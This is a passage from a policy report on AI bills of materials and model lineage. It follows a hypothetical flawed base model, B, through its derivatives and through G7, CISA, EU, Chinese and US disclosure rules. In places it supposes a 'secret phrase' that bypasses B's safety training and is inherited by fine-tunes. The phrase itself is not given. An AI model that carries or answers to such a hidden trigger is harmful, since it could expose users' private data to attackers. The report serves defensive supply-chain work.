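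| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The elements that identify a model include its name, version and producer, at least one identifier that software can look up, and a checksum of the weights or the model file. An author who doesn't know the version or can't access the file should mark that value as unknown.

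The parent model belongs under "model description", a single element that covers the model's abilities, limitations and lineage. It appears there only as an example of what an author might include. A company could write "fine-tuned from an open-weight language model" and consider the entry complete, but a program searching thousands of lists for B would miss that product. The same example covers models used for distillation, so even an entry that names B might not show whether the product contains B's weights or was only trained to imitate B's answers.

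An author can also use the "dependency relationship" element to record that one component is "largely derived" from another. This suits a fine-tune better because it links two named components. But the working group doesn't explain how much retraining it takes before a model is no longer "largely derived" from the original. Cursor itself did about three quarters of the computing work behind Composer 2, and a company in that position might argue that its model is largely its own.

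The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes all 50 elements as "not mandatory" and adds that a list does little for security until somebody connects it to vulnerability scanners and security warnings.

### What the general software guidance adds

AI products are software, so the general guidance on SBOMs applies to them too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated that guidance on 29 July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The previous version, from 2021, covered only the components a program uses directly. SBOM authors should now list indirect components as well, issue a new list with every release and correct errors promptly.

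They should also mark any missing fact as unknown or withheld. A customer who sees "parent model: withheld" can ask the supplier. If the entry is "unknown", asking is probably pointless, and the customer might try an origin test instead.

CISA's guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) fits fine-tuned models poorly. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. An adapter needs its base model, but a fine-tuned model saved as a complete set of weights runs without the base model's original file, so a product's SBOM could follow the definition and omit the base model. An SBOM may also exclude files that aren't code, and some authors may count model weights among them.

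CISA comes closer in a footnote about copied code. When a developer pastes code from another project into a program, the agency prefers that the list include that project as a component, because this makes vulnerabilities easier to trace. The same reasoning would apply to a fine-tune, which contains its parent's weights in altered form, but CISA doesn't extend it to models.

These omissions matter because, according to CISA guidance, recipients should be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect them if the vulnerable component isn't on their list. If the list omits a fine-tune's parent model, that conclusion may be false.

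### A sample entry and a silent supplier

Suppose the maker of the note-taking app also sells its compressed copy of B to other companies, under the name NoteSum. A useful entry for NoteSum could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | NoteSum 2.1 |
| Producer | The app's maker |
| Checksum of the file | 9f3c… |
| Derived from | B, version 1.0 |
| Checksum of the parent's file | 41ab… |
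| Changes made | Compressed from 16 to 4 bits per weight, no further training |
| B's training data | Unknown |

The G7 elements don't include the parent's checksum. It is worth adding because the developer's warning would contain the same checksum, so the two could be matched even if people use different names for B.

A manufacturer buys NoteSum, installs it on tablets for delivery drivers, and sells 2,000 of the tablets to a courier company. If each company passes on the whole entry, the courier company can find the tablets on the day of the warning by searching its records for B.

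Now suppose the app's maker leaves out the three rows about B and its file. The tablet manufacturer copies the shorter entry into its own list, and the courier company files that list. When the warning arrives, both companies search their lists for B, find nothing and assume they are safe, even though they accurately recorded what their suppliers told them. A digital signature on each list would not help, because it shows who wrote the list and that nobody has altered it since, not that it is complete.

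Every other buyer of NoteSum would have the same gap. The app's maker could fix this by issuing a corrected list, but the tablet manufacturer would have to notice the correction and send its own customers a new list.

### Why suppliers and buyers wait for each other

Few companies exchange such lists yet. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) blame a standoff between suppliers and buyers. Friedman led work on software bills of materials (SBOMs) in the US government for years and favours extending them to AI, but he and Leiserson openly discuss the obstacles.

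Suppliers already have most of the technical means to produce AI bills of materials. The two common SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe models and their lineage, and several companies sell tools that generate the lists. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep such lists internally, possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. But suppliers lack an agreement on which facts a list must contain. According to the memo, the G7 elements can't serve as a minimum because they are voluntary, and some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to complete in the same way. A supplier that starts now could spend money collecting facts that no customer will use.

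Buyers have trouble asking for a document that nobody has defined. If every buyer writes its own requirements, suppliers have to rearrange the same facts for each customer, and buyers need special systems to read the results. Friedman and Leiserson expect industry would then fight the requirement instead of helping to improve it.

In the meantime, they suggest a simpler contract term that requires a supplier to know what is in its product and to answer questions when a new risk appears. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of custom software and its third-party components, without prescribing a format. With this term, the courier company could ask the tablet manufacturer whether anything in the tablets derives from B, and get an answer without seeing the full list. But the company would have to hear about the flaw, realize that the tablets might be affected,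 and trust the manufacturer's answer. The manufacturer could only repeat what the app's maker had told it, unless its own contract let it ask the same question.

In the longer term, the memo proposes a full AI bill of materials with a separate field for the parent model. Friedman and Leiserson say lineage is critical for tracing inherited risks but hard to document after heavy retraining or merging. Their draft legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the bill's elements and another 180 days to put them into government contracts, so the first such contracts could be almost two years away even if a legislature adopted the draft unchanged. The draft also requires officials to consider a lineage field but not to include one.

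### Duties under EU law

Some rules are already binding, although few of them require anyone to name a base model.

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their products. This documentation includes the model's abilities, limits, size, licence and training data. B's developer would therefore have to tell a customer about B, but the customer would not have to tell the developer what it built. Annex XII, which sets out the minimum contents of the documentation, has no entry for a parent model. The form for the EU's voluntary code of practice has one, called "model dependencies", for models that modify an earlier model.

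Article 53 exempts providers from this duty if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The exemption may therefore cover many of the models whose derivatives are hardest to trace.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. The hospital, which trained B on several thousand discharge notes, would fall far below it. Composer 2 would be well above it, because Cursor's own training took about three times as much computing power as training the base model. A modifier's duties cover only its modification, so a company above the threshold would not have to document the whole original model.

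The AI Act requires makers of products it classes as high-risk, such as some systems used in hiring or medicine, to prepare technical documentation and give information to the organisations that use these products. Friedman and Leiserson note that Annex IV requires a description of the software components and the origin of the data, but not an AI bill of materials as such. These duties were not yet in effect in June, according to *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but companies do not have to name the base model in it.

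The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, covers most software and connected devices on the European market. CISA points out that it requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation but not to publish it. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours, and they must also inform affected users. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component.

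If attackers used the secret phrase against the note-taking app, these rules could alert the authorities, the app's users and eventually B's developer to the flaw. They would not produce a list of other products containing B, since each manufacturer reports only on its own products. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is unclear whether a phrase that bypasses safety training counts. The phrase would probably count if it made an app reveal private notes, but perhaps not if it only made the app write something offensive.

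### Registration in China and lists for American devices

China comes closer to a register that links products to models. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and it publishes the names. In April 2024 it told operators of apps that use a registered model to display the model's name and registration number prominently or on the product's information page.

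If B were registered, an investigator could list the apps that displayed its number. But the notice covers the model that an app uses, not that model's parent, so a company that fine-tuned B and registered the result under a new name would show the new name. A hospital's internal tool would not appear at all, because the registration rules apply to services for the public.

In the United States, the clearest binding requirement covers medical devices. Morgan Lewis explains that companies seeking approval for a device with cybersecurity risks must submit an SBOM of its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, and that the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if the list is inadequate. The agency could in principle search those lists after a warning, but it would find B only if manufacturers had treated the model as a component and named its parent.

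### The House committees' remedies

The two House committees that investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, one of which is the Homeland Security Committee, want wider rules. They argue that a renamed model inside another product is far harder to trace than the Huawei and ZTE equipment was, and that it will be too late to start asking where the models are once a threat is obvious.

Their 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a model provenance standard, which would set common rules for recording where a model came from. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would cover federal systems and that agencies could grant narrow waivers.

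The ban depends on the records, because a contractor whose supplier had sold it NoteSum without naming the parent model could wrongly certify, in good faith, that its product contained no Chinese model. But the ban could also make the records worse. A supplier now loses little by naming Qwen as a parent, but if it would lose every federal customer by doing so, it has a strong reason to write "unknown". Someone who mainly wanted to trace flaws would keep that work separate from enforcing the ban, and would apply the provenance standard to American and European models as well.

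Trump administration officials have discussed making US companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries a Reuters report of 18 November. The aim is to discourage companies from using Chinese models without restricting their use. It was not clear whether the plan would go ahead.

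Website notices would give investigators a list of companies to contact, which is more than they have now. But a notice needs detail to help trace a flaw. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models" through approved US providers. A reader could not tell from this whether a flaw in one version of Qwen affected Airbnb. The plan also would not reveal derivatives of Llama or Gemma.

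### Objections to disclosure

#### Trade secrets

Some companies treat their choice of base model as a trade secret, as Cursor may have done with Kimi. The US Commerce Department faced a similar concern when it wrote rules on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It first proposed that manufacturers and importers file a software or hardware bill of materials every year. Morgan Lewis reports that the department dropped the filing after companies objected that the information was sensitive, and instead required companies to keep supporting documents and provide them on request.

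That compromise would work reasonably well for B, because the authority only needs to be able to ask companies about their base models once somebody has found a flaw. However, it can only ask companies it already knows about. The car rule had less of this problem, because car manufacturers are few and easy to identify, while anyone can run a fine-tune.

Confidential answers between companies leak information too. A customer allowed to ask whether a product derives from B can ask the same about every other well-known model and identify the product's base model by elimination. Friedman and Leiserson accept that the largest developers treat lineage as a trade secret, and that the lineage field will often be empty for the most widely used models. They would keep the field anyway, so that the gap is visible and customers can press for an answer.

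#### Cost to small firms

A company with a legal department can complete 50 elements, but the note-taking app may have only one programmer. That person would have to describe datasets that B's developer never published, and repeat the work with every release. Such a rule could push small firms out of the market or towards closed services that do the paperwork.

This is a good argument against requiring all 50 elements, but tracing a flaw takes only the name, version and checksum of the model and of its parent. Recording these on the day of the download takes a few minutes, while recovering them two years later, after the programmer has left, could take days of testing or prove impossible.

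#### Lists that help attackers

Attackers could use a public register to find targets, just as they could use a published list of a provider's affected customers. Keeping the register confidential would reduce this risk but create a single database worth stealing.

The danger is greater for a model like DischargeWriter, which outsiders wouldn't otherwise know about, than for products anyone can use, because attackers can try the phrase on every public chatbot they find. An inventory that stays inside the hospital reveals little to anyone who has not already broken in. The risk from suppliers' statements is somewhere in between, and CISA allows suppliers to restrict who sees them.

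#### Operators who ignore the rules

An anonymous reseller that labels a small open model as GPT-5 will not file an honest bill of materials. Neither will a company that renames a model to hide its origin, the case that most worries the House committees. Disclosure rules would then burden companies that were already careful and miss the ones that caused the concern. The rules could even do harm if people treated a register of honest entries as complete.

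Most missing records probably result from neglect, as they seem to on Hugging Face. Operators are harmed by the flaws they inherit and usually want to know about them, so a rule that reaches only willing operators would still warn many people who now get no warning. It can also put some pressure on unwilling operators. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a contract requires a component list and the buyer finds a component missing from it, the omission may be a breach. But the buyer would need an origin test to discover a hidden parent model, and the test would have to be convincing enough for a court.

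Taken together, the objections count heavily against a public register and only lightly against an inventory that each operator keeps for itself.

### The three records and B's six derivatives

| Derivative | Operator's inventory | Supplier's statement | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub upload | The hobbyist probably keeps none | The model card serves as one if it names B | Would probably exempt hobbyists |
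| Insurer's fine-tune | Easy, since the insurer chose B by name | The developer can supply the exact version | Adds little, because the developer has the job record |
| Bank's custom model | Easy, since the catalogue names B | The cloud company can supply the exact version | Could show B's developer that the bank's model exists |
| Travel site's endpoint | No more accurate than the reseller's label | Every middleman has to pass it on | Could repeat a false label |
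| Hospital's private fine-tune | Works if staff recorded B before renaming the folder | The hospital should give one to the partner clinic | Works only if the rule covers internal tools |
| Model in the phone app | Works for the app's maker | Useful to business customers, though few phone owners would read it | Could list the app but not the phones |

An inventory would help the hospital most, because a one-line entry by the engineer would make an origin test unnecessary. A statement to the partner clinic would matter just as much, because the clinic has never heard of B and couldn't otherwise tell that the warning applied to it. None of the rules described above clearly requires either record for a tool that a hospital makes for its own use.

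For the insurer, the records mostly duplicate what the developer already has, but they would help show where the model is in use, which job records do not. For example, an inventory could show that the same fine-tune drafts letters for staff and answers policyholders on the website, so the insurer could switch off the riskier use first.

The travel site has the hardest case because its model can change without its knowledge. A bill of materials describes a product at one moment, and a router may send the next request to a different provider. CISA acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that issuing a new list each time could overwhelm suppliers and customers. It suggests that customers could instead fetch a snapshot automatically when they need one. For Trip Helper, that snapshot would have to come from the provider that answered the request, in a form the reseller could not alter.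 The travel site would also have to keep old snapshots to learn whether B answered its customers last month.
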